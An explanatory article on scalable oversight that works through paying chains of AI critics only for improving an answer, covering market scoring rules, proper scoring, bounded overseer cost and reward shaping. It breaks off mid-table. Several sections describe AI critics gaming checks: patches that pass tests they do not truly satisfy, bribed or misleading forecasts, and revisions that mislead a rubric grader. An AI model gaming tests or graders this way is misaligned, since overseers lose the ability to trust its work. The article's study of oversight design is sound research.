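# Paying chains of AI critics only for improving on the previous answer

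## What problem is paying for improvement meant to solve?

Paying for improvement is a way to reward AI systems that check and revise one another's work. An answer passes along a chain of AI critics, and each critic may hand in a revised version, with or without reasons. The overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI model that runs the chain and uses the final answer. The overseer pays each critic the change its revision made to the answer's score. A critic that raises the score earns money, one that leaves the answer alone earns nothing, and one that lowers the score owes money. The rule comes from economics. Hanson (2003) worked it out for groups of forecasters in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, and several researchers have since adapted it to supervising AI.

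### Work that the overseer can read but not check

Suppose a company asks an AI system to rewrite the code that issues refunds to its customers, and the result is 3,000 lines long. The engineer in charge can read all of it, see that it looks sensible and try a few refunds by hand. But she cannot easily tell whether the program pays twice when two requests for the same order arrive at the same instant, or whether it loses a cent to rounding in certain currencies. Checking every such point might take her longer than writing the code herself, which would defeat the purpose of using the AI system. Someone reading a summary of two hundred research papers has much the same problem. They can understand every sentence, but they would have to go back to the papers to notice that an important finding is missing.

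This is what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of judging AI work that the overseer cannot fully check unaided. Amodei and colleagues listed it in 2016 among five categories of AI safety problem, as *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) recounts. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) compare it to information asymmetry in economics, where a seller knows more about the goods than the buyer does. Language models are commonly trained by having people rate outputs and reinforcing those rated highly. The ratings reflect what the raters can see, so if the refund code looks right but is wrong, training reinforces whatever made it look right.

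An obvious remedy is to have more AI systems look for faults. The engineer may well find one specific objection easier to follow than 3,000 lines of code. But she cannot be sure that the objection is correct, or that the critic has mentioned the worst fault it found. The critics' usefulness therefore depends heavily on what she rewards them for.

### A fee per critique, or a reward for the whole answer

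If she pays a fixed fee for every critique, a critic can earn as much for a trivial or invented objection as for finding the double refund, with far less work.

Something close to this happened to curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. From 2019 the project offered a bounty for security flaws. It paid only for flaws that its team had confirmed, which is stricter than a fee per critique, but senders lost no money if a report was false. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), by the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports that the team confirmed somewhat more than 15 percent of reports in earlier years but below 5 percent from 2025, as reports that people had produced with AI, or under its influence, arrived in large numbers. Stenberg suspects that the money explains a good part of this, because the bounty made it easy to send in rubbish with little or no penalty.

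The case is only suggestive. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports over the same period. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg describes much better reports arriving after the bounty ended, so money was clearly not the only factor.

The engineer could be more selective and pay for critiques that look valid, specific and important, but a critique can get high marks without improving the answer much. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a critic comment on a piece of writing and a second model revise it. When they replaced smaller critics with larger ones, keeping the first draft and the revising model fixed, a judge model consistently rated the larger critics' critiques higher, but on average the revised texts were hardly better. When they kept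 the critique fixed and used a larger model for the revision, the texts improved substantially.

That suggests judging the answer itself. For the refund code, suppose an outside team has written 100 tests that none of the AI systems involved has seen, and an answer's score is the number of tests it passes. The tests are the ground truth, a standard independent of the critics and of the engineer's opinion. The engineer might then pay each critic a dollar for every test its version passes.

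But most of those passes may be somebody else's work. If the starting code already passes 60 tests, a critic that returns it unchanged collects $60, and one that breaks ten working functions still collects $50. Paying every critic according to the last answer in the chain does not help either, because a critic that did harm early on would share the reward for later repairs. Kim and colleagues make a related complaint about rewarding critics for the quality of the final revision, because a capable model may improve its text without following the critique.

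### Paying for the difference

The alternative is to subtract what was there before. Number the answers from the starting answer, which is answer 0, and let critic *t* be the one that turns answer *t* − 1 into answer *t*. The rule is then:

**payment to critic *t* = score of answer *t* − score of answer (*t* − 1)**

Suppose three critics work on the refund code in turn, at one dollar per test. Critic 1 finds and fixes the double refund and some related faults. While tidying the code, Critic 2 removes a check that had looked superfluous. Critic 3 restores the check and corrects the rounding.

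| Answer | Tests passed | Payment for total score | Payment for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting answer | 60 | none | none |
| After critic 1 | 75 | $75 | $15 |
| After critic 2 | 65 | $65 | −$10 |
| After critic 3 | 85 | $85 | $20 |
| Overseer's bill | | $225 | $25 |

Critic 2 made the code worse, so it must pay the overseer $10. If critics were paid for the total score, it would have collected $65 for the same work. Critic 3 earns $20, half of it for undoing critic 2's damage, and critic 2's $10 covers that half. The overseer pays a net $25 for code that passes 25 more tests than it did at the start. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, describe the merit of such a scheme in forecasting as not paying for the same information twice.

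The gap that Kim and colleagues found between critique and revision also matters less, because each critic in the chain submits its own revised answer. A critic earns nothing for an objection, however well phrased, that doesn't lead to a better answer.

All of this depends on the 100 tests, which let the engineer score each version of the code regardless of how persuasive the critics are.

### Why an honest forecast earns the most

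With tests, the critic submits code and the score is a count. Often, though, the answer is a probability, such as the chance that the refund code will run for a month without a fault. The overseer then needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the forecast and the outcome into a score. Some formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the score is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes the chance of a faultless month is 70 percent, and reports 70 percent, has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the same forecaster reports 100 percent, the expected score rises to 0.70.

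A proper scoring rule removes that temptation. As Wang and Pfeiffer define it, a rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected payoff by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payoff. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, in its simplest form:

**score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of both probabilities)**

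A forecaster who reports 70 percent has given 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". The squares of these numbers add up to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If the month passes without a fault, the score is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82, and otherwise it is 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02. The next table compares this report with three others the forecaster could make. The last column weights the two outcomes by the forecaster's real belief, 70 to 30.

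| Report | Score if no fault | Score if a fault | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

An honest report gets the highest score on average, because the squared terms in the score penalize overconfidence heavily. Raising the report from 70 to 90 percent adds 0.16 to the score if the prediction is right but subtracts 0.64 if it is wrong.

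Hanson explains why paying for improvement preserves this property. The payment is the new forecast's score minus the old one's, and the critic can't change the old score, so whatever report maximises the new score also maximises the payment. If the forecast stands at 50 percent and a critic's own estimate is 70 percent, moving it to 70 has an expected payment of 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08, while moving it to 90 has an expected payment of zero. A critic whose estimate is also 50 percent does best to leave the forecast unchanged.

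These are averages. The critic that moved the forecast from 50 to 70 percent gains 0.32 if the month passes without a fault and loses 0.48 if a fault occurs, even though it was honest. Hanson's argument therefore assumes that participants care about their average payment, not the risk. Since a payment can be negative, he also proposes that each participant deposit enough beforehand to cover the largest possible loss.

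### Payment and training reward

The word "pay" covers two different arrangements. A contractor, or a firm that rents out an AI critic, has its own interests, so money gives it a reason to act in a particular way. In reinforcement learning, a program computes a number called the reward for a model's output, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, without any money changing hands. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) makes this distinction, noting that most work on scalable oversight treats a model's report as a training signal and does not separately pay the model for it.

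The same formula works for both, and *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) proposes a related payment scheme explicitly as a reward for reinforcement learning. In practice, a trainer can assign a negative reward at will, whereas an overseer who wants money back from a contractor needs a deposit or a court. But the economic results assume a party that maximises its expected payment. Training pushes a model in that direction, and how far a particular model gets has to be measured.

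When a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the formula gives a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for spoiling a right one and 0 when nothing changes. Two training methods use roughly these rewards. *ReCrit* (2026) adds a small reward for keeping a right answer right and a small penalty for leaving a wrong one wrong. The penalty is meant to keep the model from becoming indifferent to persistent errors, and it is small because a large one would teach the model to revise blindly. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also gives its lowest reward to a revision that spoils a correct answer, and it discourages needless revisions of correct answers.

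### Where the idea comes from

Hanson wanted to combine two existing tools, scoring rules and betting markets. A scoring rule gets a good estimate from one person, but ten people give ten estimates, with no satisfactory way to merge them. A betting market produces a single price, but it needs people on both sides of the bet and fails when only one person knows anything. Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps one shared forecast that anyone may change by taking over the previous forecaster's position. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) later singled out a logarithmic version that suits large sets of related questions.

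In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace (2014) made a similar suggestion, which was to pay an untrustworthy informant each time the buyer's mind changes. Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a training procedure for AI systems based on a similar idea, and noticed the resemblance while working on it. Formal mechanisms followed in 2026. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise Hubinger's proposal beyond yes-or-no forecasts by rewarding each piece of information for the value it adds to the overseer's decision. Hudson and colleagues, who credit Grace, reward an AI system for adding detail to a prediction when the detail changes the decision. They also had language models choose small sets of tests to help a weaker judge compare two pieces of code.

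The payment formula looks the same in Hanson's scheme and in those that followed, but it pays for different things. Hanson's scheme scores forecasters against an event that everyone can eventually observe. Grace's pays an informant according to the buyer's state of mind, and the later proposals also measure a contribution, wholly or partly, by what the overseer comes to think or decide.

An overseer considering the rule needs to know whether the cost stays bounded when the chain grows from three critics to three hundred. She also needs to know whether a critic can profit from doing harm, since it might damage an answer to profit from the repair, or might never have to pay what it owes. Finally, she needs to know what determines the score when there aren't 100 tests to run at the end.

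## How does a market scoring rule pay for improvement and cap the total bill?

An overseer who uses Hanson's rule knows the largest possible bill before the first critic starts work. Three hundred critics cost her no more than three would, if both chains start and finish at the same forecasts. A short calculation shows both facts, and also shows that the rule rewards honesty.

### From the opening forecast to the payments

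Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the refund code will run for a month without a fault. She posts an opening forecast, say 50 percent. A critic may replace it with its own forecast, which stands until another critic replaces it. The engineer records every forecast and who made it. When the month is over, she scores the forecasts against what happened and pays each critic for its improvement on the forecast it replaced. Hanson calls this a sequentially shared scoring rule. Each new critic in effect pays off the previous one, so the engineer only has to pay off the last.

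Any proper scoring rule will work, including the quadratic one. Hanson favours the logarithmic rule, partly because it lets a critic revise one part of a forecast without changing the rest. For example, a bet that the code will fail if the bank changes its payment system does not affect the forecast of whether the bank will make the change. With three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule guarantees this.

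The logarithmic score is *b* × ln(probability given to what happened), where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* is an amount of money that the overseer chooses. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives:

**payment = *b* × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)**

Both probabilities refer to the outcome that occurred. A critic that doubles this probability earns 0.693 × *b*, whether it raises it from 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 80, and a critic that halves it loses the same amount.

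Here is a chain of three critics with *b* = 1. The forecasts are for a month without a fault.

| Critic | Old forecast | New forecast | Payment if no fault | Payment if a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 2 | 70% | 60% | −0.154 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 0.405 | −1.386 |
| Whole chain | 50% | 90% | 0.588 | −1.609 |

If the month passes without a fault, critics 1 and 3 earn money and critic 2 owes money. (The three payments seem to add up to 0.587 because of rounding.) If a fault occurs, critic 3 owes 1.386 for cutting the probability of a fault from 40 to 10 percent. The critics as a group then pay the engineer 1.609, because their final forecast was worse than the one she started with.

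### Why three hundred critics cost no more than three

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the numbers inside them. If no fault occurs, the three payments therefore add up to:

**ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7) + ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) = ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.588**

The 0.7 that critic 1 reported raises critic 1's payment and lowers critic 2's by the same amount, so it cancels out of the total, as does the 0.6. This is called telescoping, and it leaves a total of *b* × ln(last probability ÷ first probability), however long the chain is. If three hundred critics had moved the forecast back and forth between 10 and 95 percent before leaving it at 90, the engineer would still have paid 0.588. Some of those critics would have earned much more than that, at the expense of others.

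No probability can exceed 1, so the total can't exceed *b* × ln(1 ÷ opening probability). If the engineer gives each of *N* outcomes the same opening probability, 1/*N*, the most she can pay is ***b* × ln *N***. That is 0.693*b* for a yes-or-no question, 2.303*b* for ten outcomes and 6.908*b* for a thousand. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives the same bound. Payments under the quadratic rule also telescope, with a cap of *b* × (1 − 1/*N*).

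An even start gives the lowest guaranteed maximum, but not always the lowest expected bill. Suppose the engineer believes that a faultless month has a 90 percent chance. If she opens at 90 percent, she pays at most 0.105*b* if no fault occurs, but up to 2.303*b* if one does. Weighted by her belief, these maximums average 0.325*b*, less than half the 0.693*b* she would risk by opening at 50 percent. Hanson therefore advises the sponsor to open with her own beliefs, so that she doesn't pay critics to tell her what she already knows.

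The cap applies to a single chain, so an overseer who runs a separate chain for each of many overlapping questions can spend far more. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) studied this problem for parlays, which are bets that several events will all turn out in a particular way. With separate markets, the operator pays for the same information in every market that contains it. With ten yes-or-no events, there are 1,023 ways to choose one or more of them. A market for each choice brings the combined cap to about 3,549*b*, whereas one logarithmic rule covering all the joint outcomes has a cap of 6.93*b*.

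However, the single rule soon requires too much computation because the number of joint outcomes doubles with every added event. Moshrefi and colleagues therefore kept separate markets but passed information from the smaller combinations to the larger ones. When they replayed recorded bets on 83 basketball games, fully separate markets lost $174,050 in total, while their linked markets earned $31.

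None of these figures includes the overseer's own time, which the rule does nothing to cap.

### Why a single honest report earns the most

Suppose a critic acts only once. It finds the forecast *p*, believes *q* and considers reporting *r*, each of which gives a probability to every outcome. Weighting each possible payment by the critic's belief gives its expected payment:

***b* × (*q*₁ ln *r*₁ + … + *q*ₙ ln *r*ₙ) − *b* × (*q*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *q*ₙ ln *p*ₙ)**

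Since the critic can't change the old forecast's score, it only needs to make the part before the minus sign as large as possible.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that reporting honestly maximises the critic's expected payment. If the critic believes *q* but reports *r*, its expected payment changes by *b* times the average of ln(*r*ᵢ ÷ *q*ᵢ), weighted by *q*. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. The average of the ratios is *q*₁ × (*r*₁ ÷ *q*₁) + … + *q*ₙ × (*r*ₙ ÷ *q*ₙ), which is the sum of the reported probabilities. That sum is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the change can't be positive. It is zero only when all the ratios are equal, which happens only when *r* and *q* are the same, so any other report lowers the expected payment.

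Putting the honest report into the formula shows how much the critic can expect to earn:

**expected gain = *b* × (*q*₁ ln(*q*₁ ÷ *p*₁) + … + *q*ₙ ln(*q*ₙ ÷ *p*ₙ))**

The sum in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q* from *p*, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, as Devanur, Dudík and colleagues (2015) note in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets*. Any critic that disagrees with the current forecast therefore expects a profit. *When should an expert make a prediction?* (2016) gives the same result.

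If all three critics in the table reported what they believed, critic 1 expected to gain 0.082, critic 2 0.023 and critic 3 0.226. Critic 2's move was therefore worth making by its own estimate, even though it lost 0.154 when the month passed without a fault.

### What *b* buys

Multiplying the divergence by *b* converts it to dollars. Suppose *b* is $100 and the forecast stands at 50 percent. A critic that could settle the question almost for certain, perhaps by simulating a month of refunds, would expect to earn about $69. If the simulation costs $80, the critic has no reason to run it. If the engineer raised *b* to $1,000, the critic would expect to earn about $693, but the engineer's maximum bill would also rise to $693. She can't lower that maximum without also reducing the critics' incentive to investigate.

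A LessWrong post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, explains *b* in these terms and suggests that it should reflect how important the question is. An overseer might also want it to reflect how hard the question is to investigate. Extra critics don't enlarge the reward, because they all draw on the same capped sum. If earlier critics have brought the forecast to 90 percent and the next one agrees with it, finding out the truth is worth only about $33 to that critic, even though the remaining doubt may be the most expensive part to resolve.

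The overseer can also change *b* between submissions. Hossain and colleagues lower it whenever a participant submits good evidence. Since logarithmic scores are negative, a smaller *b* brings the score closer to zero, and the participant who supplied the evidence receives the difference. With the forecast at 50 percent, a participant whose evidence lowers *b* from $100 to $90 earns $6.93 whatever happens later, even without changing the forecast. The total payout still can't exceed the opening value of *b* times ln *N*, but the next participant has less to gain from improving the forecast.

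### When a critic can still do harm

The proof of honesty applies only to a critic that acts once, aims to maximize its average payment and has no other stake in the forecast. A critic that doesn't meet these conditions might still gain by making a forecast worse.

*Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014) gives a formula for a critic's expected gain that also covers dishonest reports. The expected gain from any move is *b* times the divergence of the critic's belief from the old forecast, minus *b* times the divergence of that belief from the new forecast. The critic therefore expects to profit only if its move brings the forecast closer to its belief.

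A critic's belief may be wrong. Suppose the real chance of a faultless month is 70 percent, but a critic is convinced that it is 30 percent and moves the forecast there from 50. With *b* = 1, the critic expects to gain 0.082, but using the real chance in the formula gives an average loss of 0.257. Repeated over many questions, such losses would drain a bad critic's funds or, in training, discourage its habits. But the expected loss does not deter a critic that is unaware of its mistake, and in any single month it has a 30 percent chance of earning 0.336 for making the forecast worse.

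A well-informed critic can also lose money. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had groups of three language models trade in turn under the logarithmic rule, with *b* equal to £100. In one version, the answer was "yes" only if three separate facts were all true. Each fact had an even chance of being true, and each model knew whether one of them was. A model that knows its fact is true should put the chance of "yes" at 25 percent, because the other two must also be true. If the forecast opens at 50 percent, lowering it to 25 percent has an expected gain of about £13.

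In the case Galanis used, however, all three facts were true. If every model reasons perfectly, the first loses £69 by lowering the forecast to 25 percent. The second raises it to 50 percent and the third almost to 100, and each earns £69. The total is £69 because the payments telescope. The model that lost money made no mistake, and the other two needed its forecast to work out what it knew.

Those figures assume perfect reasoning, which the models often lacked. In Galanis's first 1,772 markets, the median final probability of the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in the one just described and 0.5 in the hardest. More capable models tested in April 2026 did better in all but the hardest version. Paying for honest forecasts gives the overseer the critics' beliefs, which can still be wrong if the critics reason poorly.

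An outside interest can outweigh the payment. Suppose a critic believes the chance of a faultless month is 50 percent, but a contractor wants the forecast to look better before the code goes on sale. With *b* at $100, moving the forecast from 50 to 90 percent costs the critic an expected $51, so a bribe of more than $51 makes the lie profitable. A higher *b* raises the bribe needed, but also the cap on the overseer's total bill. A critic that will act again also has a reason to mislead, because it may profit later from correcting the others' mistakes. *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions* (Ban, 2017) finds that proper scoring rules in general guarantee honesty only in an expert's last forecast.

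### Running the rule as a market

An overseer can run the same scheme as an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a quoted price. It sells shares that pay $1 if a given outcome occurs, and a share's price is the forecast probability of that outcome. Chen and Vaughan give the formula for the logarithmic version. If traders hold *x* shares in "no fault" and *y* in "fault", the program calculates *b* × ln(e^(*x*/*b*) + e^(*y*/*b*)), and a buyer pays however much the purchase raises this number.

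With *b* at $100 and an opening price of 50 cents, critic 1 must buy about 84.7 "no fault" shares to raise the price to 70 cents. The price rises as the critic buys, so it pays $51.08 in total, about 60 cents a share. If no fault occurs, the shares pay $84.73, a profit of $33.65. If a fault occurs, the critic loses its $51.08. Apart from the factor of 100, these are the payments in the table.

Wang and Pfeiffer point out that in the market form, the purchase price already covers the buyer's worst loss, so the overseer has no debts to collect. The market form also rules out forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent, since a critic would have to buy infinitely many shares to reach them. The overseer must forbid such forecasts under the original scheme, because a critic that gave the actual outcome zero probability would owe an infinite amount.

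But a critic that has to pay in advance can move the forecast only as far as its money allows. With $20, critic 1 could raise the forecast from 50 to 59 percent. A second critic with the same belief and another $20 could raise it to 66 percent, the same forecast a single critic with $40 would reach. Devanur and colleagues prove that budgets always add up like this under the logarithmic rule, but not always under the quadratic one. A larger *b* makes the forecast harder to move. If *b* were $1,000 instead of $100, the first $20 would raise the forecast only to 51 percent.

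## How can the rule be applied to written answers instead of probabilities?

To pay critics for revising an essay, a program or a proof, the overseer needs a score that gives every version a number. Call this score *V*. Each critic earns *V* of its own version minus *V* of the version it replaced. When the overseer adds up the payments, the versions in the middle of the chain cancel out just as forecasts do, whatever *V* measures:

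**total payment = *V*(last answer) − *V*(starting answer)**

If *V* has a maximum, so does the total bill. If the engineer pays a dollar per test and the initial code passes 60 of 100 tests, the engineer will owe at most $40, even after three hundred revisions.

The incentive changes more, because an essay doesn't report a belief the way a forecast does. With a forecast, the overseer wants to learn what the critic believes, and a proper scoring rule gives the critic a reason to report it honestly. With an essay, the critic submits whichever version it expects to score highest, so the overseer is paying for bad work if bad work can get a high *V*.

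### Betting on changes to a model

In *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) extended Hanson's rule from probabilities to machine-learning hypotheses, such as the weights in a formula that predicts how people will rate films. They wanted an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which from 2006 offered $1 million for predictions of Netflix customers' ratings that were 10 percent more accurate than a baseline. A team that improved on the baseline by 9.9 percent earned nothing, and the prize was no larger for a 20 percent improvement than for 10 percent. Teams also had good reason to keep their methods secret, so the losers' work went to waste.

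In their Crowdsourced Learning Mechanism, the operator publishes a starting hypothesis. Anyone may bet on a change to it by paying a deposit. The operator then publishes the changed hypothesis, and the next participant can build on it. When betting closes, the operator releases test data that the participants have not seen and calculates each hypothesis's loss, a measure of its error on those data. Participants get their deposits back, plus or minus their profit:

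**profit = loss of the old hypothesis − loss of the new hypothesis**

Since a lower loss is better, this is payment for improvement with the sign reversed. As in Hanson's scheme, the deposit has to cover the most money the participant could lose. When the hypothesis is a set of weights, the deposit can depend on how far the participant moves them, so a small change needs only a small deposit. The operator can also give vouchers to the first few participants, who may not want to risk their own money.

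Abernethy and Frongillo prove that a participant who knows the true probabilities of the test data maximises expected profit by choosing a hypothesis with the lowest expected loss. As with forecasts, the proof relies only on the participant being unable to change the old hypothesis's loss. The loss function has to meet two mild conditions. Whatever someone believes about the test data, at least one hypothesis must be best, and any blend of two best hypotheses must also be best.

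The proof doesn't depend on the condition about blends, which essays can't meet because nobody can average two essays. The same reasoning works for any score that has a best version, and for a critic that has only an opinion about the test data, if "expected profit" means profit by the critic's own estimate. With text, however, the overseer loses any assurance that critics can find the best revision. For some formulas, a participant can calculate the most profitable change it can afford. No such calculation produces the best 3,000-line program, so a critic can only submit the best version it has found.

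The operator's total cost is the starting hypothesis's loss minus the final one's, because the intermediate losses cancel when the payments are added up. If this difference has an upper limit, the operator can scale all payments to fit a budget.

The scale of the payments also determines who bears the risk of bad revisions. In one example, a firm pays a dollar for every bit of data it stores, and participants try to improve how it compresses that data. If the firm pays them a dollar for every dollar they save it, its expected total cost is the same whatever they do, because they keep all the savings and reimburse all the damage. If it pays 40 cents per dollar, it keeps 60 cents of each dollar saved but also bears 60 cents of each dollar of damage. An engineer who pays a dollar per passed test should therefore value each one at more than a dollar.

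### The same formula in reinforcement learning

Trainers of reinforcement-learning systems use such differences for another purpose. A system learns slowly when it earns a reward only at the end of a long task, so trainers often add bonuses for progress. Badly chosen bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles around its starting point.

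In Klassen's smaller, numerical version, each step loses 1 point, and each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one back then yield 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle scores highest by repeating them forever and never collecting the 100 points at the goal. If stepping back also forfeits the 3 points, the round trip yields −2 points and is no longer worth repeating.

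Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), the authors of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. The trainer assigns each state a number, called its potential, and adds this bonus to every step:

**bonus = γ × potential of the new state − potential of the old state**

Here γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 1, the bonus has the same form as a critic's payment. Such a bonus doesn't change the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions). They also proved that a bonus of any other form can change the best policy in some environments.

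*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that the bonuses over a whole run telescope, adding up to the last state's discounted potential minus the first state's potential. The system can't change the first state, and in an endless run with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the last state's discounted potential shrinks to zero. The bonuses can therefore speed up learning without making a worse policy score higher than a better one.

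The theorem gives less assurance for a chain of critics, because it preserves a goal that the trainer has already specified through the main reward. The critics have no main reward, and the overseer is rewarding exactly *V* of the last answer. If *V* is a poor measure of quality, the theorem does not correct it.

The theorem also assumes that one agent takes all the steps. Suppose the refund code passes 75 tests, and further progress requires reorganising how it stores orders. This breaks 10 tests at first but allows the next revision to reach 95. A single agent making both revisions would lose $10 and then earn $30, so it would go ahead. If two critics made one revision each, the first would lose $10 and the second would earn $30, so the first would have no reason to start unless it could do the whole job in one revision.

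Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the theorem to several players. They proved that these bonuses don't change the game's Nash equilibria, which are the sets of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. But each player receives a bonus at every step, including steps that other players cause. If the engineer used this scheme with three critics and *V* as the potential, she would pay for the whole improvement three times, once to each critic.

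The classical guarantee requires a potential that doesn't change during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. An overseer should likewise score the whole chain by one standard. If the engineer added harder tests halfway through and scored each version with the tests she had at the time, the next critic might lose money despite improving the code.

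### Hidden tests

For code, the obvious *V* is the number of hidden tests a version passes. Suppose three critics raise the refund code's pass rate from 60 to 95 percent. Critic 1 fixes the double refund, Critic 2 fixes the rounding errors by storing amounts in cents instead of dollars, and Critic 3 fixes the handling of slow replies from the bank. But a separate program that prepares the monthly tax report still reads the amounts as dollars, so Critic 2's change makes it overstate every refund a hundredfold. None of the 100 tests runs that program.

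The last two columns of the table show what would have happened if the engineer had had 20 more tests, all for the tax report.

| Answer | Passed, of 100 | Payment | Passed, of 120 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting answer | 60 | none | 80 | none |
| After critic 1 | 75 | $15 | 95 | $15 |
| After critic 2 | 90 | $15 | 90 | −$5 |
| After critic 3 | 95 | $5 | 95 | $5 |
| Overseer's bill | | $35 | | $15 |

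With 100 tests, critic 2 earns $15 for a revision that leaves the company with a false tax report. It would have earned the same $15 if it had also corrected the report program, so it had no financial reason to check. Critic 3 may well notice the fault, but it would earn nothing for repairing it. With 120 tests, any later critic would earn $20 for the repair.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a real case with the same structure, a repair to Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The repair changed a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, and the tests checked that function's output. A second function, which turns web addresses into links, needed a matching change. No test ran the second function, so a patch that left it unchanged passed every test.

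The Django case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that researchers use to test AI programmers. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 attempted all 500, and 85.0 percent of its patches passed the hidden tests. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the human developers' fix and wrote new tests, which counted only if the human fix passed and the model's patch failed. Only 58.2 percent of the patches survived, so the original tests had accepted many patches that behaved differently from the human fix.

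A patch that behaves differently from the human fix isn't always wrong, though. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an earlier audit of 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Running all the developers' available tests exposed 68 as wrong, while automatically generated comparisons with the human fix flagged 260 as suspicious. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. Generating more tests therefore isn't enough, because someone also has to know what the right result is.

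*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the affected code from tests that run it but accept a result that only looks correct. The tax report is a gap of the first kind. The engineer would leave a gap of the second kind if she checked that a refund request returned the message "refund issued" but not that the money had moved.

Keeping the tests secret helps, but a critic can still guess what testers usually check. Abernethy and Frongillo suggest a stronger safeguard for prediction tasks. The operator asks for predictions on a large set of cases but pays according to a small sample that it doesn't reveal in advance, so participants have to do well on the whole set. This works because the sample represents the whole task. A test suite is usually a list of things someone thought to check, so the engineer would get closer to a representative sample by replaying randomly chosen real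 orders through the entire system, including the tax report.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If the overseer has fixed the statement of the theorem, the checker's verdict is about as reliable as a score can be. She still has to rule out shortcuts such as "sorry", a command in the proof language Lean that stands in for a missing step.

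If *V* is 0 for an incomplete proof and 1 for a complete one, the critic that supplies the last step collects the whole payment, even if others did most of the work. The overseer could divide the theorem into smaller statements beforehand and pay for each. If the critics chose the statements, they could add easy ones to earn more.

For software, the checker needs a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The checker covers every input the specification allows, including those that tests would miss. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0 to 95.1 percent. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. Only 56 percent of its specifications passed an audit, and most of those that failed left out part of the required behaviour.

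In the refund code, a specification that required only that "no order receives two refunds" would accept a program that never refunded anybody. The engineer can't let the critics write the specification unless she has some other way to check it. Some changes can't be captured in a specification at all. In a second benchmark with larger tasks, Ma and colleagues left out 22 of 266 tasks because what the change did couldn't be expressed in the verifiers. Usually this was because the change only renamed or moved code.

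### Rubrics

An essay has no tests or formal specification, but the overseer can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a model grade every version. A rubric for a summary of two hundred papers might give points for including the main findings, reporting the numbers correctly and noting where studies disagree. A critic then has no reason to improve anything that isn't on the list. It also gets the same reward for misleading the grader about a criterion as for meeting it, and this danger is greater when the score is the overseer's own opinion.

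The payments telescope only if the overseer records one grade for each version and uses it in both payments that depend on it. Models don't always give the same text the same grade. Suppose the overseer gives a summary 72 points when she pays its author, but 68 when she calculates the next critic's improvement. She then pays for 4 points of improvement that never happened, and this can happen at every step.

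### Why preferences may have no score behind them

Many overseers would find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to score either one. They could pay a critic $1 if a judge prefers its version to the previous one and charge it $1 if the judge prefers the previous one. But these payments may not match the changes in any *V*.

Suppose three summaries, A, B and C, rank as follows on three criteria:

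| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Coverage | B | C | A |
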